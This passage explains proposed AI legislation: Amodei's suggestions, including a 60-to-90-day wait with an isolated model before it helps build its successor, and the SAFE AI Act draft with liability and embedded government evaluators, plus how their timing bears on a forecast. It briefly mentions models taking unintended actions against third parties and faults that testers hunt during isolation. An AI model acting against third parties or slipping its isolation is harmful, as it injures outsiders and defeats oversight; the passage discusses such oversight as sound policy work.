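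The legislation Amodei outlines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) addresses both questions. The power to block risky training would affect what developers build. Mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies would mainly give managers better evidence for deployment decisions. Amodei also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This wait would apply to internal use, which a law about release would not cover. Testers who need two months on average to find a fault would find it 63 per cent of the time in 60 days and 78 per cent in 90. The wait would help only if the model stayed properly isolated and the testers used the time to look for faults.

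The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put more weight on deployment incentives. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Liability gives developers a reason to pay for alignment earlier, but, as at Boeing, only where managers know about the risk, so the evaluators matter. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would directly affect what gets built.

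Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, just as the ministry's forecast ended. The assessor should therefore leave most of their direct effects out of the table and consider only whether developers would change their plans in anticipation.
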